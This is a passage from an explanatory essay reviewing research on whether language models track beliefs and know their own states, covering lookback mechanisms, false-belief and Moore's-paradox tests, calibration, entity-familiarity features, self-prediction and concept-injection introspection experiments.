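Davidson held that believing anything requires the concept of belief, and models can answer questions about what people in stories believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, does this. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither person knows what the other did. If asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle.

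The model finds the coffee in four steps:

1. It labels the people, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Carla is the second person, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink. These labels are present at the words for the people and containers in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label "second drink" (layers 33 to 38).
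3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. Attention finds the place in the story where the same two labels are stored, and brings back "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to look back at the story again, and fetches the word "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. A lookback works like a cloakroom, where the attendant puts the same number on a coat and on its owner's ticket so that the owner doesn't have to carry the coat.

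The best evidence for the labels comes from a test with two stories that had different drinks. In the first story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In the other, it was "tea", the first drink. The researchers took the activation at the end of the second prompt and put it into the model while it processed the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the first story and the wrong answer for both. In those layers, the activation evidently carried the label "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model could answer correctly without the inserted activation.

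If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model makes another label for this fact and uses it in a second lookback, so it now answers that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. The model thus tracks who did what and who could see it, which in Butterfill's terms is a large part of what a mindreader does.

It needn't involve much of a concept of belief, though. In a story like this one, nobody believes anything false. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and it does, so the model could answer by looking up what she put in the cup. It would only have to detect when a character had no way of knowing. Other researchers have found models using similar labels to track objects in texts that have nothing to do with belief.

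*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that when a story involves one character's belief about another's belief, the model reuses the internal slot it uses for simple beliefs. If so, a model may not need a separate kind of storage for second-order beliefs. The paper also cites a study of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know.

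### When the user is wrong

Language models can have more trouble recognizing that someone holds a false belief when that person is the user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. One task uses questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, even if X is false. The 15 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, answered questions about false beliefs correctly 80.7% of the time when a third person held the belief and 54.4% when the user did. The paper calls the user's beliefs "first-person", but the test doesn't measure whether a model knows its own beliefs.

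The published version covers 24 models. Nature Asia's press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives separate results for models released from May 2024 onwards. These were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the false belief was someone else's, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older ones.

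A model that can say what Mary wrongly believes must be able to separate belief from fact to some extent, so its failure with the user's false beliefs needs another explanation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models, including several from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher for false claims.

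The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. In 42.9% of a sample of responses, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other responses. When Nguyen and Salim then told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. When they told the models to check facts, it fell to 37.2%.

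So the models were often answering the wrong question. Children who fail the false-belief test make a similar mistake when they say the character will look where the chocolate really is. A model would also make this kind of mistake if it applied Byrne's rule to someone else, who may disagree with the model about the facts.

The improvement shows that most of these failures don't come from lacking the concept of belief. But the successes are weak evidence that the models have it, because a model can get "Do I believe that X?" right by noticing that the user has just typed "I believe that X". In many of the responses, the model did little more than repeat the statement.

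### It's raining, but I don't believe it

Moore's paradox, which Shoemaker used in his argument about George, provides a test that a model can't pass by matching sentences in the prompt. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said a sentence such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and asked whether it made sense.

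Overall, the models accepted these sentences more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. Rewording the second half made little difference. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because someone reading aloud doesn't vouch for what she reads. Acceptance was higher in the worksheet version, by 53 points on average when the models reasoned in writing first and by 40 when they didn't. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models were therefore sensitive to whether Robin was asserting the first half.

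To find out whether they got there by thinking about what Robin believes, Zheng and colleagues asked each model two kinds of question. As a speaker, what could it say in a given situation? As a listener, what situation could a speaker be in, given what she said? The answers should be related by

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a speaker would never say the sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, and the listener should rule that situation out.

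The models answered differently as speakers than as listeners. Suppose Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but stubbornly believes it is open. As speakers in this situation, the models would say only that the gate isn't closed. As listeners, they answered that someone in the same situation might say, "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Reasoning in writing made such mismatches more frequent. When the Qwen models and Haiku reasoned in writing, they mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time.

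Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. This is an object-level belief, like knowing that "a red big ball" sounds wrong. George works out for himself what he can't sensibly assert, whereas these models seem to have learned it from text.

### Knowing how likely one is to be right

The tests so far concern other people's beliefs, or beliefs in general. Research on a model's own beliefs usually starts from a 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as showing that models can be well calibrated when they answer questions about their own knowledge.

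A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 90% confident, for instance, it should be right nine times out of ten. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two measures. The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

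where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions and get six right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% for the six right answers, 15% for the four wrong ones | 0 | 0.015 |

Model A is overconfident. B and C both have a gap of zero, but B's confidence may reflect only its usual accuracy of about 60% on such questions. C is less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which improves its Brier score.

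ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some needed careful calculation, and some could hardly be answered at all, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute for each question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and larger models within a generation had better scores, so current ones may well do better.

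A model can score well without knowing anything about itself. Nearly everyone would be unsure about the kiosk in Madrid, so a model could give a low figure because it knows that the *question* is hard. To rule this out, we need to compare the model with an outsider who can also judge how hard questions are. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison and, according to Binder and colleagues, found some evidence that a model was better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model, trained on the same data, was about the first model's knowledge.

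That suggests the confidence depends partly on something inside the model. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) adds a different kind of support, describing a model that was trained to put its confidence into words and then gave low confidence for most of its errors. The internal signal existed before this training, which mainly improved how the model translated it into a stated figure. Of the abilities a self-model needs, the model had the signal and gained better control. Whether it represents the signal as a fact about its own belief remains open, because training could improve the stated figures without this, just as a more accurate scale improves a thermometer's readings.

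### Names the model knows

Researchers have found part of the signal that separates names a model knows facts about from names it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to look for features that were active almost only for known names or almost only for unknown ones.

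They found some features that worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan", the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues also showed that these features affect what the model does. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined to answer nearly every question, even one about a famous basketball player. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but when they strengthened the "known" feature, it made up an answer. The "unknown" feature seems to work partly by weakening the attention that fetches facts about a name.

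The features came from the base model, before developers had trained it to decline questions it can't answer, so chatbot training apparently put an existing signal to a new use. Other models can leave the same signal unused. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four Polish models on famous names, obscure real ones and invented ones. Even in the smallest model, a simple probe could almost perfectly separate the famous names from the invented ones before the model began to answer. But the models confidently described athletes who had never existed. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined to answer twice and hedged once.

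In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka found a direction for familiarity in the activations of Gemma-4-12B, a newer model that does decline some questions. Shifting the activations one way along this direction raised the model's refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. A model can therefore have the signal without acting on it.

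The "unknown" feature could mean either "I don't know this person", which would be a belief about the model's own knowledge, or "this person is obscure", which would be a belief about the person. Both are usually true of the same people, because models know least about people whom few texts mention.

Brzezinka's results on famous athletes favour the more modest reading. The four Polish models recognised the names about equally well, but under strict marking the smallest got none of the 42 athletes fully right and the largest got 19. For these athletes, the measures of familiarity poorly predicted which answers were right. The signal seems to indicate that a name is familiar, and a model may recognise a name while having learned hardly any facts about the person. People make the same mistake when they feel sure they know the capital of a country they have often heard of.

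To test whether a feature tracks what the model knows or how famous something is, one could train a model on many facts about an obscure village without making the village famous in any other text. The feature should then respond to the village as it does to Paris only if it tracks knowledge. However, it would be hard to keep the model from inferring that a village with so many texts about it is famous.

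### Predicting oneself

If a model has information about itself that nobody else has, it should be able to predict its own answers better than an outsider can. Binder and colleagues tested this. For example, they might give a model the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and ask for the next country. Separately, they would ask, "What would be the second character of your response?" If the model's answer to the first question was "Togo", the correct answer to the second was "o". They also asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply at once, with no written reasoning.

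At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%. The training might simply have taught it how GPT-4o tends to behave, so Binder and colleagues trained other models to predict the same target from the same kind of examples. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also beat Llama at predicting GPT-4o, by 49.4% to 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap.

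Two further results are harder to explain by training alone. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but the models also learned to estimate how likely their other answers were. For example, if a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Llama's average error in such estimates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o's error was still 21.3 points after training on Llama's behaviour. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it what had changed. Where its old and new behaviour differed, GPT-4o predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

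This is good evidence that the models' predictions depend on something the outsider lacks. But Binder and colleagues suspect that the model is simulating itself. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it would first compute "Fuji", as it would when continuing the sentence, and then read off the "u". That would explain why it can't predict the main character's name in a story it would write, since it would have to simulate far too much text.

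Singh and colleagues point out that such a simulation gives a model privileged access without second-order computation. The model can represent Fuji, the mountain, and then work out the spelling without representing "Fuji" as what it would itself say. Like Byrne's rule, this method can give a model true beliefs about its own tendencies if the model understands that the question is about itself. But the experiment would work just as well if the model took the question to be "What comes next, and what is its second letter?"

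Models without such training do less well. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald compared two ways of testing what a model knows about grammar: asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, and measuring whether it gives "The keys to the cabinet are here" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is". If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no sign of this in the 21 open models they tested. Both methods gave mostly correct results, so the models knew a lot of grammar, but they seemed to answer questions about grammar as they would answer questions about anything else.

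Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a more positive result for models without special training. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- The model predicts a particular word of its own answer, such as the fifth.
- It predicts how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.
- It works out which of five similar questions led to an answer it gave.
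- It writes ten clues to a secret word, from which a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average, models did better on these tasks when the behaviour was their own than when it was another model's (p = 0.021, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if there were no real advantage). No model was best at every task. Models that did well on one task didn't reliably do well on another, which counts against a single general ability to introspect.

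The comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues', because the outside models had no training on the behavior of the model they had to predict. A model that knew nothing about how any particular model behaves could still show an advantage at predicting itself. If it always predicted what it would say itself, it would be right about itself fairly often and about others less often. That advantage would come from being the same system it was predicting, and would require no knowledge specific to itself.

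The ethical dilemmas look more promising, because the model has to predict an answer that differs from its immediate one. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict what it would decide after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. They then examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. They conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis. If so, the model may predict its considered answer by thinking a little more about the dilemma, which doesn't require it to think about itself.

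### Reporting which belief is stronger

The most direct attempt to test second-order belief is to give a model two conflicting answers and ask which is stronger inside it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) started with facts that a model knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and added a false claim to the prompt, such as that an encyclopaedia gives the capital as New York. The model reasoned in writing before it answered.

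To measure the strength of each answer, the researchers took activations from many points in this reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a separate run of the model. In that run, the model was continuing a neutral sentence that promised to describe something. If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in the activation. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of activations in which it was present:

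dominance = activations that yield the answer / all activations tested

If Paris appeared in 120 of 200 activations and New York in 40, their dominance would be 0.6 and 0.2, a difference of 0.4 in favour of Paris.

This difference behaved much as a difference in strength of belief should. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its median was 0.61 when the prompt contained no false claim and 0.21 when it did. In Gemma 3 27B, it fell from 0.45 to −0.35, so the false answer became the stronger one. It fell further when the claim came from a reliable source than when it came from an anonymous Reddit post. When the researchers strengthened the weaker answer, the model's final scores moved towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Strictly, dominance measures how prominent an answer is, and a person can have a thought in mind without believing it. Still,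 these results are reasonable evidence that the measured states help determine the model's answers.

All this concerns object-level beliefs. To test whether the models could also report these beliefs, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high. They showed each model 30 labelled prompts, describing the labels only as "brain activation" scores, and asked it to label new ones. Chance accuracy with three labels is 0.33. On factual questions, Llama's accuracy was 0.46 for the true answer's dominance and 0.54 for the false answer's, while Gemma's was 0.48 and 0.42. On a second task, about what a pronoun refers to, Llama was barely above chance.

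Singh and colleagues then asked whether one needs to look inside the model to do this. They trained simple probes on nothing but the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome" for a prompt claiming that Rome is the capital of France. As these vectors are the same in any text, the probes had no information about what the model had computed, or even that the prompt contained a false claim. They did at least as well as the models:

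| What the score is about | Llama's own report | Probe on Llama's input vectors | Gemma's own report | Probe on Gemma's input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| False answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes pick up something simple, such as how common a name is. Models have more information about France than about a village in Finland, so the correct label is likely to be higher for France. A model could learn from the 30 examples that common names tend to get high labels, and answer without using its own beliefs.

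The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they could learn from up to 450 examples. The models also may not have used the names in this way. Even so, a score of 0.54 is no evidence of privileged access, because it is possible to score as well without such access.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They left the text of the prompt unchanged and inserted an activation that encoded the false answer, reasoning that the model's reports should stay the same if it were only reading the text. But the share of prompts for which Gemma rated the false answer's dominance as high rose from 17% to 47%. Singh and colleagues reply that the reports of a model that judges by the names would also change. Such a model computes its judgement from internal representations of "France" and "Rome", and the inserted activation interferes with that computation. The report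 changes because the intervention changed what the model was judging, and the same intervention might change its answer to a question about Rome.

A better test could use the fact that dominance depends on more than the names. The same false claim about Rome is more persuasive from an encyclopaedia than from Reddit, but a probe given only "France" and "Rome" can't distinguish the two prompts. If a model's reports matched this difference, they would have to depend on more than the names too. But anyone who reads the whole prompt can guess that an encyclopaedia is more persuasive, so the model should be compared with a second model that is given the whole prompt and has been trained on the first one's scores, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

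## Whether language models can detect changes in their internal states

A model's report of which of two answers is stronger inside it may be based only on the prompt. Concept injection, a new use of steering, rules this out. The experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations while it processes unrelated text, then asks the model about its own state. The experimenter knows the true answer because they produced the state, and the text is the same with or without the injection. Any difference between the model's answers in the two cases must therefore come from inside the model.

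### Asking a model whether it notices

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried this on nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. To get a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

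An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because an injected concept makes a model more likely to write about that concept, and after writing the word, the model can infer from its own text that something is wrong. By Lindsey's standard, Opus 4.1 failed one trial in which it denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then changed its answer.

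Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, has no false positives, and is tested on 100 trials, 50 of which contain an injection. Its 10 yes answers are all correct, so a yes is strong evidence of an injection. But 40 of its 90 no answers are wrong, so a no is weak evidence and only lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to 44%.

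The model usually failed to report weak injections. Sometimes it denied an injection while plainly influenced by it. When injected with "ocean", for example, it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections took over the answer completely. A model injected with "vegetables", for instance, wrote about how good fruits and vegetables were for it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

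An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. A model injected with the concept of bread might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it mention bread. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

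The explanation in the prompt seems to help a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. We also can't check most of the details that models add to a correct answer. A model that calls the thought "overly intense" may have made this up, perhaps because the prompt led it to expect something strange.

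### Thoughts, text and intentions

The vectors come from a model's reactions to text, so the model might process an injected concept as just another word it had read. In a second experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, injected an unrelated concept at the tokens of that sentence, and asked either which word the model was thinking about or what the sentence was. All nine models could often name something related to the injected concept and still copy the sentence exactly. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because the middle layers of a model are known to contain information more abstract than the words themselves. That doesn't explain why a question about "thoughts" makes the model use this information while a request to copy makes it use the text.

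The third experiment is the most interesting for self-knowledge because the model uses information about its earlier state without being asked to introspect. Users can sometimes write the start of a model's answer themselves, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled the answer "bread", and then asked if the model had meant to say that. Normally, the model called the answer an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for saying it.

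The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's verdict can't have changed because it reread the conversation and worked out what it would have said. The change must have come from its earlier activations. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, at the tokens of the follow-up question, didn't have this effect. It seems that the model compares the prefilled word with a trace of what it had been about to say. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, and the layer that had worked best in the first two experiments was not effective here. Lindsey concludes that the models have several mechanisms for introspection.

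Finally, Lindsey tested whether models can control their internal states. While a model copied a sentence, its activations matched the vector for "aquariums" more closely when Lindsey had told it to think about aquariums than when he had told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. All nine models showed the difference, though most still represented the concept to some extent when told not to think about it. Lindsey acknowledges that this may not require introspection, because a model might give more attention to a word it has been told is important, as it would if asked to write about aquariums. Aoki and colleagues found only small and inconsistent effects when they hid from the model what it was supposed to control.

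Lindsey lists other limits. Each experiment used only one prompt or a few, and the vectors may have meanings for the model besides the intended one. Injections also never occur in training or ordinary use, so it is unclear what the results imply about normal conditions. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but capability and success were not strongly related among the others. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

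### How an injection becomes a yes

Models don't learn to detect injections in ordinary training, so the ability must depend on something they learned for another purpose. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They separated *detection* (saying that there is an injection) from *identification* (naming the concept), which Lindsey had counted together.

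Identification is easier to explain than detection. If a researcher adds the direction for bread in a late layer, we should expect the model to be able to write "bread". Detection requires the model to answer yes or no, and the direction for bread doesn't obviously favour either answer. Macar and colleagues traced detection to a two-stage mechanism. Some features, which they call gates, push the model towards its default answer, "No". Others, which they call evidence carriers, become active soon after the injection and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these suppress the same gates. Identification relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

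As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose the model chooses only between "Yes" and "No", and normally scores "No" 4 points higher than "Yes". The probability of "Yes" is then 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%. If an injection suppresses the gates enough to reduce this lead by 2 points, the probability rises to 12%. If it reduces the lead by 5 points, "Yes" scores 1 point higher than "No" and has a probability of 73%.

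How far a concept's vector points in a single "yes" direction explains a good part of why some concepts are easier to detect than others, but not all of it. Macar and colleagues tested this with pairs of concepts. They injected the vector for one concept minus the vector for another, and then injected the opposite vector. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could produce a yes, because they have opposite effects along that direction. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, both injections worked 23.3% of the time.

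The base model lacks this arrangement. It claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from every stage of training. The first version that could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one was trained by direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In their own smaller training run, this method raised detection to 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. Training on the better answers alone left detection 13.5 points below the false alarm rate. Every kind of training data they tried was enough by itself, so the subject of the answers hardly mattered.

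This helps explain Lindsey's finding that base models can't do the task, since the training partly works by teaching the model to answer "No" reliably unless an injection changes the answer. But it also makes the ability look less like general access to the model's internal states.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

Training chatbots to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts. Earlier research found a direction in chatbots' activations that is responsible for much of their refusing. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma3-27B, the model's detection rate for injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

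A change in the model's general readiness to say yes could produce this pattern. In the simplified example, suppose that removing refusal cuts the lead of "No" from 4 points to 2. Without an injection, the probability of a yes rises from 2% to 12%. With an injection that takes off 2 points, it rises from 12% to 50%. The signal from the injection is no stronger than before, but it has a larger effect on the answer. The result therefore suggests that the model already had most of the information and that its training kept this out of its answers. It doesn't mean that the model became better at detecting changes in its internal states.

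Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that it had detected an injected concept, though its answers barely showed this. They injected the concept only during the first exchange of a conversation and stopped before asking about it. The model could then detect the injection only through the stored results of its earlier processing, which attention draws on when the model reads the question. The injection raised the probability of a yes answer only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when they converted each layer's activations into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, the probability of "yes" was close to 100% around layer 60 of 64 for some prompts, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

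The results depended heavily on the prompt. After the model had read a document explaining how a transformer could have access to its earlier states, an injection raised the probability of a yes from 0.8% to 39.9%. A vaguer question, which asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, worked well even without the document. But a model can answer that question just because the concept of bread is active, without detecting that it was injected. The document also made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, leading it to claim that it detected an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

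Part of the effect may also be that injections make a model's answers less stable when it is uncertain. Injections hardly changed responses to questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, an injection moved the probability of a yes by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several prompts, this shift was larger than the one for the question about injections.

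### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections with no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama detected 31.7% with none in 50. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

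"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their mistakes to be closer to the truth, such as "cake" for "bread". They appear to have detected that something had happened, and then produced whatever word came most easily.

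Lederman and Mahowald also found that they could change identification without changing detection much:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" in the first exchange with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This improved identification more than detection at every layer. When they did it without an injection, the models still never claimed to detect one.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection stayed about the same, but from the middle layers onwards, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
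- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after 15 to 43, depending on the layer of the injection.

The simplest explanation is that right answers come mostly from the injection, which keeps pushing the model towards "bread" until it writes the word. This is a problem for how Lindsey counted successes. Naming the concept, which looked like the more impressive half of the task, may be an ordinary effect of steering, and only the model's "yes" is a candidate for introspection.

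Even a yes from Qwen should be interpreted with caution, because at many layers it said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this didn't happen. There, an injection still led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials with one setting, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Qwen detected its own injections more often than it made either error, so it seems to have some real sensitivity to them. Lederman and Mahowald count this as introspection, and compare it with a well-known theory that people often sense that something has affected them and then make up an account of what it was.

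Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that seems to point the other way. They gave Qwen a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. With the best prompt, the activations two layers before the end favoured "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the right answer and "death" 89% of the time when it was, but they never favoured "cats" or "bread" when those were right. Across all nine concepts, the activations carried 1.66 bits of information about the right answer out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17, which is like narrowing nine equally likely options down to about three. Qwen had to answer with the concept's number in a shuffled list, so a tendency to write the word "programming" couldn't have produced this result.

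The model therefore retains information about the concept. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that an effect can persist without the model recognising it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. In their object-level explanation of the result, the injected pattern stays in the model's stored activations, and later processing uses it to answer the question, much as it would use a word. They write that none of their results requires a process that represents the model's state as a state.

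### Odd states and altered states

In Lindsey's first experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from the rate of correct answers which one the model detects. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. In these trials, they didn't alter the activations, but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept.

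When the choice was between an injection and nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported an injection after the gaslight prompt. That isn't clearly a mistake, because being told that it is obsessed with sushi is some evidence to a model that someone is interfering with it, and neither available answer was correct. The models also failed when Singh and colleagues added manipulation of the text as a third option, which is more telling. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed.

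Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports track irregularity in general, not interference with activations. But a model could be aware of a state without knowing where it came from. A passenger who can't tell whether the boat or her lunch made her sick still knows that she feels sick. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly note that a strange prompt also changes the activations, so a model that confuses a strange prompt with interference may be wrong only about the source of the change. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could genuinely monitor its states and not know their origin, and that passing their test wouldn't prove that it did monitor them. Their result shows that we shouldn't describe these models as aware of being steered, but it leaves open whether they are aware of their own states in some weaker sense.

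In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider detecting an internal change to be introspective access, provided that the report meets Lindsey's criteria and so isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. They therefore reject the choice between detecting anomalies and introspecting. In their experiment, designed with Lindsey's criteria in mind, the model reads ten numbered words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the number of the affected word or with "none", and only its first token counts.

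On average, Llama-3.1-8B found the right word in 44% of trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, compared with 10% for a random guess among the ten words. But Zou and colleagues had first screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. The injected vectors were also three to six times as long as the activations to which the researchers added them, so the disturbance was large. And Llama named a word in 37% of the trials without an injection. However, when the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the word for the concept, without an injection, the models answered correctly in at most 11% of trials, so they weren't just picking the word that didn't fit.

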